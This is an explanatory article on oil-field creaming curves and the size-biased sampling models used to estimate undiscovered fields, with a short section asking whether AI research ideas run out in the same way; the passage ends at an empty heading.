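# Oil-field creaming curves as a model of how large discoveries run out, and what they say about AI ideas

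## Oil fields, exploration wells and the creaming curve

A creaming curve plots the total volume of oil and gas discovered in a region against the effort spent searching. In many well-explored regions the curve climbs steeply and then flattens, because explorers find the largest fields early and later finds are smaller. Petroleum geologists and statisticians have based forecasts on this pattern since the 1950s, mainly to estimate how much oil remains to be found. Their usual explanation depends on three general conditions: there is a limited number of things to find, they vary greatly in size, and the large ones are easier to find than the small ones. Research ideas in AI might meet the same conditions, and if they do, researchers should already have found most of the largest ones.

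### What explorers look for

Most petroleum began as plankton and algae that settled on a sea or lake bed and were buried under later sediment. Heat and pressure turned the remains into oil and gas, which then moved through fractured rock towards lower pressure. Much of it escaped at the surface, but some collected in porous rock beneath a layer it could not pass through. Each such accumulation is a field. A field's size here means the volume that producers can recover from it, which is less than the volume in the ground. Many petroleum papers call a single accumulation a "pool" or a "deposit", but here "pool" means the whole set of fields that a search could find.

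A play is a group of oil fields and drilling targets that share a geological origin, with the same source of oil and the same kind of rock and trap holding it. Companies test targets in places with no known field by drilling exploration wells called wildcats. If a wildcat strikes oil, the company may drill appraisal wells to measure the find, according to *Exploration activity*, an official Norwegian page on norskpetroleum.no.

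A giant is a field with at least 500 million barrels of recoverable oil, or the equivalent in gas. That much oil was about a week of world crude supply in 2009. Sorrell and Speirs (2009), in *Methods of estimating ultimately recoverable resources*, a review for the UK Energy Research Centre, reproduce a 1993 count of the world's oil fields by Ivanhoe and Leckie, which comes to this:

| Recoverable oil in the field | Number of fields | Share of all oil found |
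|---|---|---|
| 500 million barrels or more (giants) | 370 | about 75% |
| 100 to 500 million barrels | 961 | about 19% |
| Under 100 million barrels | 39,833 | about 6% |

Less than 1% of fields held three quarters of the oil. The largest, Ghawar in Saudi Arabia, held about 140 billion barrels, as much as 280 fields of the minimum size to count as giants. Klemme estimated in 1984 that the five largest fields in a basin hold anywhere from less than a tenth to more than three quarters of its recoverable oil, depending on the type of basin.

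There is less agreement on why sizes are so unequal. One popular explanation is that the oil in a field is the product of several factors, such as the area of the trap, the thickness of the rock and the share of the rock that is empty space. If four of these are twice their ordinary values, the field holds sixteen times as much oil. Quantities that arise this way tend towards a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of size follows a bell curve and the sizes themselves have a long tail of very large values. Kaufman, Balcer and Kruyt (1975), in *A Probabilistic Model of Oil and Gas Discovery*, assumed that distribution. But Kaufman (1992), in *Statistical Issues in the Assessment of Undiscovered Oil and Gas Resources*, wrote that a convincing geological reason for it was still missing. Some petroleum statisticians prefer a power law, which implies many more small fields. Both distributions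 concentrate much of the oil in a few large fields, which is undisputed, so the disagreement is mostly about the small ones.

### How to read the curve

A creaming curve plots the running total of discovered volume in a region against the number of wildcats, counted in the order they were drilled. Each wildcat moves the line one place to the right, and a successful one also raises it by the size of the field, while a dry one leaves its height unchanged. Up close, the curve looks like a staircase with very uneven steps, where the tall ones are giant fields.

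The slope over any stretch of the curve is the volume found per wildcat, which equals the success rate multiplied by the average size of a find. If one wildcat in four succeeds and the average find holds 40 million barrels, the curve rises by 10 million barrels per well. A flattening curve could therefore mean that wildcats fail more often or that the fields they find are smaller. The evidence suggests it is mostly because the fields are smaller. Sorrell and Speirs report that success rates in most regions have fallen only gently or not at all, apparently because better technology makes up for the dwindling number of undiscovered fields. Worldwide, the rate rose from one well in six to one in three over the half-century before 2008. In the Middle East it rose from 24% to 33% after 1972, but the curve there still flattened considerably.

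Creaming curves plot discoveries against the number of exploration wells because a plot against time would go flat whenever a recession or a war halted drilling, even with plenty of oil still in the ground. A plot against wells simply stops until drilling resumes. Zapp was the first to use drilling effort in this way, in 1962. He assumed that each further unit of drilling would find as much as the last, and estimated 590 billion barrels for the United States, a figure that Sorrell and Speirs consider unrealistically large. Five years later Hubbert, the geologist best known for forecasting the peak of American oil production, found from the drilling record that the yield per unit of drilling had been falling roughly exponentially.

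The vertical axis also needs care, because estimates of a field's size usually grow for decades after its discovery. In a study of 99 Canadian oil fields, Barker and colleagues found that the estimates had nearly doubled. Analysts normally credit the current estimate to the original discovery, which is sensible, but estimates for old fields have had decades to grow and those for recent fields have not. Without a correction for this, the curve makes finds appear to shrink more than they really have.

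Many discovery records have the expected shape. *Assessing Undiscovered Reserve Potential*, an analysis of 13 petroleum provinces, describes much the same sequence in plays that lasted ten years and plays that lasted more than sixty. Explorers find large fields as they identify the play, then smaller but still significant ones, then numerous small ones as the play nears exhaustion. On the North Sea curve published by norskpetroleum.no, the Statfjord and Troll fields appear as tall early steps. The curve then levels off for a long period, interrupted in 2010 by Johan Sverdrup, a very large field.

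The pattern is most reliable inside a single play. Across a wider area, explorers tend to open plays in order of ease, and the largest play may come late, as in the Michigan basin. The curve for the whole area then has several rises. World Oil's *Global deepwater creaming curve*, which covers discoveries under more than 400 metres of water, showed no sign of flattening. Deepwater wells had found just under 50 million barrels of oil equivalent each on average, and the latest hundred had averaged more than 100 million. New plays had kept opening, and the most recent, beneath the salt off Brazil, had delivered the largest finds up to then. Whether finds appear to shrink therefore depends partly on where the analyst draws the boundary, which is hard to do for rocks and probably harder for ideas.

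### Two assumptions and a dartboard

The standard explanation of creaming within a play needs only two assumptions. The first is that the pool of fields is finite and each discovery removes one, and the second is that larger fields are more likely to be found next. In Kaufman and colleagues' version, a field's chance of being the next discovery equals its share of the undiscovered volume. Statisticians call this size-biased sampling without replacement, or successive sampling.

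According to Kaufman, Gordon suggested in 1981 picturing oil exploration as a game of darts. A player throws without aiming at a board scattered with targets of different sizes. Each dart is a wildcat well, which makes a discovery if it hits a target and is a dry hole if it misses. Once hit, a target is removed from the game. In the example Kaufman draws, seven darts produce three discoveries and four dry holes. A target with ten times the area of another is ten times as likely to be hit by the next dart, so the big targets tend to be hit early, leaving only small ones.

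The player in this game has no skill. Real geologists do aim, and where their surveys pick out large fields, those fields should be found even earlier. According to Sorrell and Speirs, creaming occurs even without such skill, as long as the search is no worse than random, field sizes are highly unequal, and fields with more oil generally cover more ground. Arps and Roberts, two petroleum researchers, estimated in 1958 that recoverable volume rises with roughly the 1.275 power of a field's area. On that estimate, a field with ten times the oil of another covers only about six times the ground, so a random dart is about six times as likely to hit it.

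All of this holds on average. On a particular board, a large target can go unhit for many throws by luck, and an analyst can use the model to calculate how likely that is. The model covers only the sizes of successive discoveries, so the number of dry holes between them requires a separate assumption.

### Where the model came from

Explorers noticed long before statisticians did that the larger fields in a play tend to be found first; Kaufman calls this part of the industry's folklore. Arps and Roberts were the first to build a model on it, using data from hundreds of fields and thousands of wells in the Denver-Julesburg Basin, in and around Colorado. The basin was unusually well suited to a model that treats wells like darts thrown at a board, because most of its oil sits in lens-shaped traps that seismic surveys do not easily identify. A field's area was therefore a natural measure of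 how easy it was to hit. Arps and Roberts sorted the fields into size classes and related the number found in each class to the number of wildcats drilled. Treating each class separately made the method flexible, but it ignored how every discovery changes the odds for all the remaining fields, whatever their class.

In 1975, Kaufman, Balcer and Kruyt dropped the classes and modeled each discovery as a draw from a single pool of all the undiscovered fields in a play. The analyst needs only the sizes of the finds in order of discovery, with no record of dry holes. They compared the statistics of major plays in Alberta with simulated discovery histories. A year later, Barouch and Kaufman derived an exact expression for the expected size of each successive find.

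The creaming curve gets its name from Meisner and Demirmen, two Shell employees who in 1981 called the shrinking of finds as exploration advances the "creaming phenomenon". Their model explained it differently, by assuming that the advantage of large fields fades as drilling goes on. Sorrell and Speirs point out that companies were plotting such curves well before then, despite a claim that Shell invented them in the 1980s.

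### The question for AI

When the model is applied to AI, fields correspond to research ideas, such as a new neural network design or a better training method, and the pool is all the ideas that AI researchers could find. An idea's size could be measured by its compute-efficiency gain, the factor by which it cuts the computation needed to reach a given performance. Search effort is measured in researcher time or experiments instead of wildcats. If ideas do form such a pool, and large ones are easier to find, then after decades of search the largest should already be known and new ones should bring smaller gains. A late large jump, meaning a single discovery made after long search and far larger than other recent ones, should be rare.

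This bears on a dispute over whether AI progress will be continuous. Some people expect many modest improvements, perhaps in quick succession, with each generation of systems similar enough to the last that developers can learn from earlier failures. Others think a single insight could put one laboratory's systems far ahead of everyone else's in a short time. If progress is continuous, developers can try out safety methods on systems slightly weaker than the ones they worry about, and governments get some warning. After a large jump, methods that worked on the old systems might fail on the new ones before anybody had checked, and rivals might be unable to catch up with the laboratory that had the idea. Depletion of large ideas would help explain why progress might be continuous, and researchers can test that explanation against a record of past discoveries.

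It would not settle the whole dispute. Progress could jump without any large idea, for example if a modest gain was enough to let a system do research unaided, or if a company suddenly spent far more on computation. And even if large finds are rare per experiment, laboratories that run ten times as many experiments will make them more often per year, at least until few are left.

The comparison looks most doubtful where it assumes a fixed pool of discoveries. No new oil fields form on any timescale that matters to a driller, but research may well add to its own pool, since one discovery can make others possible. That would be like opening a new play, and new plays kept the deepwater curve from flattening.

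## Calculating how finds shrink when large fields are easier to hit

Anyone who knew the size of every field in a pool could work out the odds of the dart game by hand. Under the rule that Kaufman and colleagues proposed, the chance that a particular field comes next is

size of that field ÷ total size of all the fields still unfound

Each discovery therefore raises the odds that any given remaining field will be found next. A field's depth, its location and the date of the last discovery don't affect those odds.

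### A pool of ten fields

Take a play with ten fields, of sizes 100, 50, 20, 10, 5, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, perhaps in millions of barrels. They add up to 200, so the mean is 20. The largest field has a chance of 100/200, or 0.50, of coming first, while the smallest has a chance of 0.005. To get the average size of the first find, multiply each size by its chance and add up the results:

(100² + 50² + 20² + … + 1²) ÷ 200 = 13,080 ÷ 200 = 65.4

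That is more than three times the pool mean. The second find averages about 50, but this average takes longer to calculate because the odds depend on which field was found first.

The same calculation gives the chance that the largest field is still undiscovered. After one draw it is 0.50. To get the figure after two draws, suppose first that the field of size 50 is found first, which has a chance of 0.25. The remaining fields then total 150, so the chance that the second draw misses the largest field is 50/150. This case contributes 0.25 × 50/150 = 0.083, and adding the cases for the eight other possible first finds gives 0.20. After three draws the chance is 0.06. If size made no difference, the three figures would be 0.90, 0.80 and 0.70.

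Larger fields tend to be found earlier, but not in strict order of size, so finding a small field before a big one is not evidence against the model. In the model, the three largest of the ten fields are found first, in order of size, only one time in ten. All ten are found in exact order about once in 1,350 tries.

Real geologists do not have the list of sizes, since many of the fields are still in the ground. The usual remedy is to treat the sizes of all n fields as independent draws from some distribution, with a density f(x) that describes how common fields of size x are. Barouch and Kaufman worked out the probability density of the first k finds on that basis. Pitman and Tran (2015), in *Size-biased permutation of a finite sequence with independent and identically distributed terms*, give a formula equivalent to this:

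[n! ÷ (n − k)!] × [x₁f(x₁) × … × xₖf(xₖ)] × E[1 ÷ (D₁ × … × Dₖ)]

The first factor counts the ways of choosing which fields fill the first k places. Each product x·f(x) multiplies how easy a field of size x is to hit by how common that size is. D₁ is the total size of the unfound fields just before the first find, D₂ the total just before the second, and so on. These totals are unknown because they include the fields that remain after the kth find, so the formula takes an average, written E, over the possible sizes of those fields. For the first find in a very large pool, the formula reduces to x·f(x) divided by the mean field size.

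The rule is not specific to oil. Pitman and Tran mention an early use in the study of elections, with a candidate's appeal in place of size. Handcock, Gile and Mar (2012), in *Estimating Hidden Population Size using Respondent-Driven Sampling Data*, applied it to surveys in which members of a hard-to-reach group, such as drug users, recruit one another. People with many contacts tend to enter these surveys early, so the decline in contacts among later recruits helps estimate how many people the survey has yet to reach, much as shrinking finds help estimate how much oil is left.

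### From drawing to waiting

Drawing fields one at a time is hard to analyse because the odds at each step depend on all the earlier finds. In *Successive Sampling in Large Finite Populations*, Gordon (1983) avoided this problem by linking the order of discovery to independent random waiting times.

Imagine that every field has its own alarm clock, and that explorers find the field when its alarm goes off. Alarms on large fields tend to go off sooner. After search effort t, a field of size x is still unfound with chance

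e^(−xt)

In any short further stretch of effort, the chance that the alarm for a field of size x goes off is proportional to x, however long it has been silent. So when an alarm goes off, the chance that it belongs to a particular field is that field's size divided by the total size of all fields whose alarms were still silent, which is the same as the drawing rule.

The advantage is that each field's odds can now be calculated separately. In the ten-field pool at t = 0.05, the chance that the largest field is still unfound is e^(−5), or 0.007. The chance is 0.37 for the field of size 20 and 0.95 for the smallest. Adding up the chances that each field has been found gives an average of about 3.8 discoveries by that stage.

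The variable t measures search effort, like the number of darts thrown in the dart game. The chance that m darts all miss a target covering 1% of the board is 0.99 to the power m, which is very close to e^(−0.01m). As long as wildcats are no better aimed than before, t is proportional to the number of wildcats. If better surveys make every field twice as easy to hit, finding each field takes half as many wildcats, but the order of discovery stays the same, so an analyst can use the order of finds without any record of dry holes.

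It also means the model can be right about sizes and wrong about success rates. If a wildcat's chance of success is proportional to the total size of the unfound fields, then once explorers have found three quarters of the oil, wildcats should succeed a quarter as often as at the start. Sorrell and Speirs report that success rates in most regions have held up far better than that, so later wildcats must have moved the clocks on much further than early ones did. Tarach (2023) models success rates separately in *Online Resource A (ESM_A.pdf)*, the mathematical supplement to a study of oil production in the Gulf of Mexico and Norway. In Tarach's formula, the number of wells per discovery rises as the unfound total falls, and in one version the strength of that effect changes as drilling accumulates.

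### How fast the next find shrinks

We can use the clocks to calculate the average size of the next find at any stage of the search. Let X be the size of a field picked at random from a large pool, before any exploration, and let E[…] mean the average over the pool.

A field of size x is still unfound with chance e^(−xt), so the share of all fields still unfound, written u, is E[e^(−tX)]. Among those fields, the density of sizes is f(x)·e^(−xt) ÷ u. Large sizes have become rarer than they were in the original pool, because large fields have had less chance of escaping. The next find favours large fields again, which brings in another factor of x. Its density is therefore proportional to x·f(x)·e^(−xt), and its average size is

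E[X²e^(−tX)] ÷ E[Xe^(−tX)]

At t = 0, this is E[X²] ÷ E[X], which is again 65.4 for the ten-field pool. The starting value also equals the pool mean multiplied by 1 + c², where c is the standard deviation of the sizes divided by their mean. If all the fields are the same size, c is zero and the first find's expected size equals the mean. The more unequal the fields, the further the first find's expected size is above the mean.

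If t increases by a small amount, the average size of the next find falls by that amount multiplied by the variance of the next find's size. This variance is positive whenever the fields in a pool differ in size, so the average find shrinks in every such pool, and it shrinks faster where sizes vary more.

Most realistic size distributions require a computer from here on. With lognormal sizes, Barouch and Kaufman had to rely on approximations and simulation, which led Uppuluri and Patil, in *Sampling Proportional to Random Size*, to study the gamma distribution instead, where exact formulas exist. (Fuller and Wang later reduced the lengthy simulations to compact formulas.)

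The gamma distribution has a density proportional to x^(a−1)·e^(−λx). The number a sets its shape, with smaller values giving more unequal sizes, and λ only sets the units. The mean is a/λ. It is convenient because multiplying the density by e^(−xt) just replaces λ with λ + t. The unfound fields therefore still follow a gamma distribution with the same shape, on a smaller scale, and the rest takes three steps:

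1. The share of fields unfound is u = (λ ÷ (λ + t))^a.
2. The extra factor of x raises the shape from a to a + 1, so the next find averages (a + 1) ÷ (λ + t).
3. Dividing by the pool mean a/λ, and using the first step to replace λ ÷ (λ + t) with u^(1/a), gives

next find ÷ pool mean = ((a + 1)/a) · u^(1/a)

The formula gives these values for two pools:

| Share of fields unfound (u) | Next find ÷ pool mean, a = 1 | Next find ÷ pool mean, a = 0.5 |
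|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.03 |

When a tenth of the fields remain, average finds have shrunk by a factor of 10 in the a = 1 pool and by a factor of 100 in the more unequal one. Average finds in the more unequal pool are larger than in the a = 1 pool at first, but much smaller by the end.

The remaining oil shrinks faster than the number of remaining fields. When a share u of the fields is still undiscovered, those fields hold a share u^(1 + 1/a) of the oil. With half the fields found, a quarter of the oil remains if a = 1, and an eighth if a = 0.5. The creaming curve, which plots the share of all the oil in the pool found so far against the number of discoveries, is therefore 1 − u^(1 + 1/a).

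The remaining fields also take a lot of effort to find. In the a = 1 pool, raising the share of fields found from half to nine tenths takes eight times as much effort as finding the first half. In the a = 0.5 pool, it takes 32 times as much. An explorer who makes few discoveries over a long stretch of drilling might conclude that the pool is nearly empty when many small fields remain.

These figures assume a large pool, but they are only modestly off for small ones. Pitman and Tran give exact results for any number of fields whose sizes follow a gamma distribution. With a = 1 and ten fields, the average size of a find falls in a straight line from 1.82 times the pool mean for the first find to 0.18 times for the last. The large-pool formula gives 2 times the mean for the first find.

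### The discoverability exponent

So far a field with ten times the oil has been exactly ten times as easy to find, although for random darts the figure was only about six. In some plays the feature that shows up on a survey may have little to do with either volume or area. Kaufman describes a simple generalisation from a 1979 paper by Bloomfield and others, which raises each size to a power β, the discoverability exponent. A field's chance of coming next becomes

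(its size)^β ÷ the sum of (size)^β over all the unfound fields

With β = 1 this is the original rule. With β = 0 every unfound field is equally likely to be found next, whatever its size. As β grows without limit, the order of discovery approaches largest to smallest. If wells land at random, like darts, Arps and Roberts's estimate of how volume rises with area makes β equal to 1/1.275, or about 0.78.

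The clocks need only a small change, which Tarach works through in detail. A field of size x is now still unfound after effort t with chance e^(−t·x^β). To see how much depends on β, take the gamma pool with a = 1 and suppose that explorers have found half of its fields. Somewhere in the pool there was a field ten times the mean size. The chance that it is still there is:

| Discoverability exponent | Chance that the large field is still unfound |
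|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | about 0.25 |
| 0.5 | about 0.06 |
| 0.78 (random darts) | about 0.003 |
| 1 | about 0.00005 |

The last figure, e^(−10), is the chance that a field ten times the mean size is still undiscovered when half the fields have been found. With a = 1 and β = 1, that halfway point comes when t equals one divided by the mean size. With β = 0, size doesn't affect the chance of discovery, so the large field has an even chance of still being undiscovered at the halfway point.

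Every row has the same pool and the same number of remaining fields, but the chance differs by a factor of about 11,000 between the top and bottom rows. The case against late large finds therefore depends on the exponent β. A finite pool alone is not enough, because if β is zero, the average size of the next find stays the same even as explorers use up the pool.

*Observed oil and gas field size distributions* (1988), a US Geological Survey publication on fields off the coast of Texas, refers to strong evidence that larger fields tend to be found earlier than they would be in random sampling. That is good reason to think β is above zero for oil, but the rows for 0.25 and 1 give very different results, so analysts have to estimate the exponent from discovery records. Whether it is high for research ideas is a separate empirical question.

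The assumption that explorers sample fields in proportion to size also matters for official forecasts. The Geological Survey of Canada and the US Department of the Interior both built assessment systems that drop this assumption when they work out each field's size from its rank in the pool. Schuenemeyer, Kaufman and Faith (2016), in *Has the Largest Field Been Discovered Yet?*, found that dropping it substantially changes the predicted number and sizes of the remaining fields.

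The exponent β could also change during the search. In Meisner and Demirmen's model of creaming, β falls linearly as the number of wildcats grows, and the pool of fields is in effect infinite, so discoveries never deplete it. They assumed lognormal field sizes. If the logarithm of size has standard deviation σ, weighting fields by size to the power β raises the average logarithm of a find by βσ², so this average also falls linearly as drilling continues. Foreman and Hinde later claimed to find this linear decline in some Australian basins, though Kaufman found it hard to follow how they had tested for it.

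Early finds can shrink in much the same way in an infinite pool with a falling exponent β as in a finite pool with a constant one, so an analyst cannot tell from the shrinkage alone how later finds will behave. If β falls to zero and stays there, average finds in the infinite pool level off at the pool mean, and a very large field is always possible. In a finite pool with β = 1, average finds keep falling. In the a = 1 example, they are down to a fifth of the pool's original mean when a tenth of the fields remain.

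### What heavier tails change

In gamma pools, the largest fields hold a smaller share of the volume than they do in real oil regions. The largest tenth of the fields holds 33% of the volume when a = 1 and 44% when a = 0.5. In a lognormal pool with σ = 2, it holds 76%, which is closer to what geologists see.

With β = 1, the first find in the lognormal pool averages about 55 times the pool mean, compared with 2 or 3 times in the gamma pools. But the large fields also run out much sooner. When half the fields have been found, the next find averages about 0.22 times the pool mean, and when a tenth are left, it averages about 0.02. That is close to the 0.03 in the gamma pool with a = 0.5, even though the lognormal pool's first find was far larger.

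So when β = 1, a heavier tail makes late large finds less likely, at least if "large" means some fixed multiple of the pool mean. When β is low, a heavier tail makes them more likely, because the pool contains many more very large fields and they aren't reliably found early. If the lognormal pool has 1,000 fields, about 16 are at least ten times the mean size. After 500 discoveries, the average number of these still unfound is 8 if β = 0, between one and two if β = 0.25, 0.02 if β = 0.5, and effectively zero if β = 1.

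An exponent of 0.5 is enough here to bring out the largest fields early, because the order of discovery depends only on x^β. In a lognormal pool, halving the exponent has the same effect on the order as halving the spread of the logarithms of size. When sizes are extremely unequal, even a weak link between size and ease of discovery means that most of the largest fields are found early. It is risky to rule out late surprises when the pool has a heavy tail and the exponent is near zero. At β = 0, about one find in 64 from the lognormal pool is at least ten times the mean, at every stage of the search, compared with one in 22,000 from the a = 1 gamma pool.

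Few plays have enough fields to show which size distribution is right. According to Kaufman, Prokhorov showed in 1964 that with fewer than 100 observations, it is hard to distinguish a lognormal distribution from a gamma. The best data set Kaufman describes covers the Lloydminster play in western Canada, which has more than 2,500 known deposits. A lognormal distribution fitted the data well except for the very largest and very smallest deposits. Those exceptions matter because the early finds depend on the largest fields and the late finds on the smallest.

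Pitman and Tran prove, for β = 1, that if the share of fields smaller than x is proportional to x^a near zero, the last finds shrink in proportion to u^(1/a). This is the same rate as in a gamma pool with that value of a, and it holds however large the biggest fields were. The long-running argument among petroleum statisticians about tiny fields therefore bears on how the last finds shrink. Schuenemeyer and Drew argued that small fields are much more common than the records suggest, because companies do not report finds that are too small to be worth producing. Davis and Chang disagreed, using data from Kansas and the Denver-Julesburg Basin. Kaufman considered the question open in 1992.

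*The Fractal Nature of Hydrocarbon Deposits* supports the power law. Small fields are then so numerous that the average size and the share of fields unfound both depend on the smallest field geologists count, so neither is meaningful. Total effort is still a usable measure. Suppose that the number of fields larger than x is proportional to 1/√x, up to some maximum, and that β = 1. Late in the search, the average find is 0.5/t, so it halves each time total effort doubles. The average find in a gamma pool eventually falls at the same rate.

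The scatter around that average differs greatly between the two pools. About one late find in 640 is at least ten times the current average in this power-law pool, compared with about one in 23 million in the a = 1 gamma pool. Large late jumps are much more common where tiny fields are plentiful, even though large fields are just as easy to hit. These jumps are large only relative to other recent finds. If total effort has grown a hundredfold since some earlier point in the decline, the average find is a hundredth of what it was then, so a find ten times the current average is only a tenth of the earlier average.

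## Estimating the fields that remain

The calculations so far began with a full list of field sizes and worked forward to the order of discovery. A petroleum analyst has to work backwards, using the record of which fields have been found, and in what order, to estimate how many are left and how large they are. Several methods do this, but they can give quite different answers from the same record, particularly about very large fields.

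### Preparing the record

The analyst starts by choosing a single play, because the sampling rule assumes one pool of comparable fields. Most plays lie within one rock formation, but Kaufman notes that in California and some Rocky Mountain basins a single play can include several. Experts agree on the general definition of a play but often disagree about where a particular one ends. The US Geological Survey had to settle the boundaries of about 250 plays for its 1989 national assessment. Merging two plays can make the estimate of the discoverability exponent badly wrong.

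Analysts next correct recent size estimates for the growth still to come, based on how much fields usually grow at each age. Oil & Gas Journal's *Oil gas field growth projections wishful thinking or reality* describes the usual calculation. To find the growth from age 19 to age 20, analysts take all the fields that passed between those ages during the sample period and compare their size estimates before and after. The figure for ages 4 to 5 may come from an entirely different set of fields. Analysts then multiply the yearly growth factors to get the expected growth over a field's lifetime.

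Suppose the record contains a find of 100 million barrels from sixty years ago and one of 40 million from last year. If new fields usually double in estimated size, the recent one will end up at about 80 million, which makes it a fifth smaller than the old one rather than three fifths smaller. But this correction is a forecast, and nobody can yet check it for recently found fields. The projection in Oil & Gas Journal's article, for example, assumes that American fields keep growing for 90 years after discovery.

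Small fields cause a different problem, because companies often leave them out of the record. In *Predicting the Time Rate of Supply from a Petroleum Play*, Kaufman, Runggaldier and Livne (1979) modelled the costs for the North Sea, where developing a field took an investment of about $296 million plus $1.12 for each barrel in the field. That comes to roughly $4.10 a barrel for a field of 100 million barrels and $1.30 for one of 1,500 million. Companies in the model produce both fields when oil sells for $12 a barrel, but only the larger one when it sells for $5.

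Petroleum economists call this filtering economic truncation. The cutoff moves with prices and costs, so the same pool can produce different records in different decades. *Observed oil and gas field size distributions* compares state and federal waters off Texas, where production costs differ, and finds that the recorded size distributions differ too. According to *Economic implications of petroleum field size distributions* (Attanasi and Drew, 1990), the steep rise in gas prices in the late 1970s and early 1980s exposed part of the distribution that truncation had hidden, where each smaller size class held more fields.

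Schuenemeyer and Drew (1983), in *A procedure to estimate the parent population*, proposed a way to estimate the missing fields. They sorted the fields of well-explored areas into classes, each covering a doubling of size. Among the larger classes, which companies report reliably, the number of fields rose by a roughly constant factor from one class to the next smaller one. They conjectured that the same factor applies to all the smaller classes. If the factor is 1.4, each class has 1.4 times as many fields as the class above it, each half the size, so it holds 0.7 times as much oil. All the classes below the cutoff would together hold about 2.3 times as much oil as the smallest class above it. *Forecasting rates of hydrocarbon discoveries in a changing economic environment* (1984) similarly allows for truncation when estimating what was left in the northern and central North Sea.

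Someone who only cares about large fields can more easily pick a size that companies have always reported reliably and ignore everything smaller. The sampling model still works because each field's discovery time is independent of the others, so leaving out the small fields doesn't change the odds among the large ones. However, this leaves fewer finds to work with.

### Counting fields by size class

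Arps and Roberts's method estimates how thoroughly wells have searched for fields of each size. Drew, Schuenemeyer and colleagues refined it for the Denver basin, where Arps and Roberts had worked, in *Petroleum-Resource Appraisal and Discovery Rate Forecasting in Partially Explored Regions* (1980).

A dry well rules out more ground for large fields than for small ones. If the fields in some class are circles with a radius of one mile, a dry well rules out any such field centred within a mile of it. Together, all the wells rule out the ground within a mile of any well. The same wells might have ruled out an entire basin for large fields but only a tenth of it for small ones.

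The analyst also needs the total area of the search, meaning the part of the basin where companies are willing to drill. Drew and colleagues inferred this from how crowded the wells were. They compare the problem to dropping discs at random inside an outline on the floor and then erasing the outline. The more the discs overlap, the smaller the outline must have been. On average, n discs of area a inside a region of area B cover

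B(1 − e^(−na/B))

and the analyst solves for B. The answer for the Denver basin was about 10,000 square miles, or a fifth of the whole basin.

If wells have exhausted an area A for some size class, the share of that class already found is

1 − (1 − A/B)^c

The exponent c measures how well companies choose where to drill. It is 1 for a random search, and higher if they drill the more promising ground first. The analyst estimates it from how quickly discoveries in the class have slowed.

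For fields of about 2 to 4 million barrels, the calculation at the end of 1957 went as follows:

1. Wells had exhausted 4,165 of 10,624 square miles, leaving a share of 0.608 unexplored.
2. With c at 2.577, the share of fields still undiscovered was 0.608^2.577, or 0.277.
3. Companies had found 34 fields, which had to be the other 0.723 of the total. The total was therefore 34/0.723, or 47, and 13 were left.

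The method handles each class separately, so it needs no assumption about the shape of the size distribution. It also needs no geological reports. Companies' geological knowledge enters indirectly, through where they chose to drill. When Drew and colleagues gave the model only data from before 1956, it accurately predicted the sizes of the fields found from 1956 to 1974.

The figures also give a rough estimate of the discoverability exponent β. Fields of 2 to 4 million barrels held about eight times as much oil as fields of 0.25 to 0.5 million, and covered 3.2 times as much ground. The value of c was about 2.6 for the larger fields and between 1 and 1.4 for the smaller. Early in the search, the larger fields were therefore six to eight times as easy to find, which puts β at roughly 0.9 to 1. Random drilling would have made them only 3.2 times as easy to find, in proportion to their area,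 for a β of about 0.56. (Arps and Roberts's formula gave 0.78, but area rose more slowly with volume among these fields.) The higher β from the drilling record suggests that geologists chose where to drill better than chance, at least for the larger fields.

The method is of little use for very large fields. The largest size class in the Denver basin contained only one field, and Drew and colleagues did not estimate c for it because one field can't show a trend. They accept that this is a general problem. By the time there are enough discoveries to estimate how many large fields remain, explorers have usually found most of them.

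### Weighting each find

Other estimators keep all the fields in one pool and give each find a weight, as in survey sampling. A sampled item that had a one in four chance of being selected stands for four items in the population. Kaufman describes how Fan applied this method in 1992 to a seismic survey that had identified 94 underground structures off the US coast. The survey ran along grid lines and could detect a structure only if a line crossed it. Fan used each structure's dimensions to calculate the chance of a line crossing it. From the resulting weights, Fan estimated that the survey had missed about 16 structures, most of them small.

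In the discovery model, the chance that explorers have found a field of size x after search effort t is 1 − e^(−xt). Each find of that size therefore stands for

1 ÷ (1 − e^(−xt))

fields in the original pool. At t = 0.1 the weights are:

| Size of the find | Chance of discovery by now | Fields it stands for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.095 | 10.5 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 1.58 |
| 50 | 0.993 | 1.007 |

A find of size 1 suggests that nine or ten more like it are still in the ground, while a find of size 50 suggests that almost none are, since explorers would very likely have found any others by now. If the discoverability exponent β isn't 1, x^β replaces the size x.

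Fan knew the spacing of the grid, but an analyst can't measure t directly and has to estimate it from the finds. Gordon's method, moment matching, uses the fact that early finds are larger than later ones by an amount that depends on how far the search has gone. A simple version works on the ten-field pool from earlier, with sizes 100, 50, 20, 10, 5, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. Suppose the first five finds are 100, 5, 50, 20 and 10, in that order, and the analyst knows nothing about the other fields.

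The analyst splits the record after the second find. Let s be the search effort at that point and t the effort at the end. For any t, the weights give an estimate of the complete pool, from which the analyst can calculate how many fields and how much oil explorers should have found by s. They actually found 2 fields and 105 units of oil, and only s = 0.012 and t = 0.058 reproduce both figures. With these values, the estimated total from the five finds is 9.8 fields, compared with a true total of 10.

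That success is mostly luck. If the analyst splits the same record after the third find, t is about 0.17 and the estimated total is 6.0 fields. Kaufman (1986), in *Finite Population Sampling Methods for Oil and Gas Resource Estimation*, had the same problem with fields in the western Gulf of Mexico, where the moment-matching estimate appeared sensitive to where he split the sample.

Andreatta and Kaufman's "anchored" estimator needs no split. It uses one fact about the pool, such as its total volume, which geologists can estimate from the amount of oil-bearing rock. The analyst then chooses the t at which the weighted finds add up to that total. In the ten-field example, the correct total of 200 gives t = 0.108 and an estimate of 7 fields. An estimated total of 225 gives 9.8 fields, so overestimating the volume by one eighth raises the estimated number of undiscovered fields from 2 to nearly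 5.

On North Sea data, the anchored estimates were very close to those from maximum likelihood, the method described next, in each of seven size classes. Kaufman takes the agreement as a sign that the two methods are mathematically related, and Bickel, Nair and Wang later worked out the relationship. The agreement is therefore only limited support for the estimates, because two related methods that use the same data and sampling rule can easily be wrong together.

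All these weighting methods also assume that every undiscovered field is the same size as one already found. In the ten-field example, the estimate of 9.8 fields implies that 40 units of oil remain, when only 15 do, because the analyst can't know that the missing fields are mostly smaller than 5. The weights can also never imply an undiscovered field larger than the largest found so far. To allow for a larger one, the analyst has to assume something about the shape of the size distribution.

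### Fitting a distribution to the finds

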